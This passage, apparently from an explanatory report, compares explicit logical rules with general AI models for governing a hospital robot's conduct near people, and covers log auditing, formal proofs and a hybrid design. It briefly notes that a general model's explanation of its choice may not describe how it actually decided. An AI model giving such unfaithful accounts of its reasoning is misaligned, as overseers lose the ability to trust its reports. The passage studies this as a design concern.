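With the designers' propositions, staff can use the log to tell a detector error from a bad rule. If near_person was true and the robot sped up anyway, the fault lies in the software that applies R1, and retraining the camera would not help. Staff can also change the definition of near without changing the rule about interruptions.

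A general model offers no such separation. It can explain its choice, but the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model reached the decision. NormAct's planners returned their reasoning along with their actions, and the scoring rightly ignored the reasoning. A new instruction may also change behavior unrelated to the complaint, as the rising number of conflicts between goals and norms in NormAct suggests, so the hospital would need to repeat its tests after every change.

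With an explicit formula, a solver can also prove that two rules conflict or that no trace can break a rule, which no number of staged encounters can establish. But such a proof is only about the symbols. Marconato and colleagues give the example of verifying that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. If the network's "pedestrian" means something else, the proof can be valid and the car still dangerous. The hospital therefore gains from an explicit vocabulary only if someone regularly checks the labels against the facts.

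The two approaches can work together. At every step, a general model could answer the fixed question "is anybody within two meters?", and the robot could log the answer and apply R1 to it. The same model could also describe in its own words anything in the scene that might call for different conduct, much as NormPredictor does. NormPredictor's notes named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes, and Gemini 3 Pro then followed the norm in 50.2%, so Zhao and colleagues could measure the quality of the notes separately from their use. On the ward, such notes would often be wrong, so a robot that obeyed every one would be unreliable. But if a note read "a patient is lying on the floor" and no label covered that, the designers would know which proposition to add.
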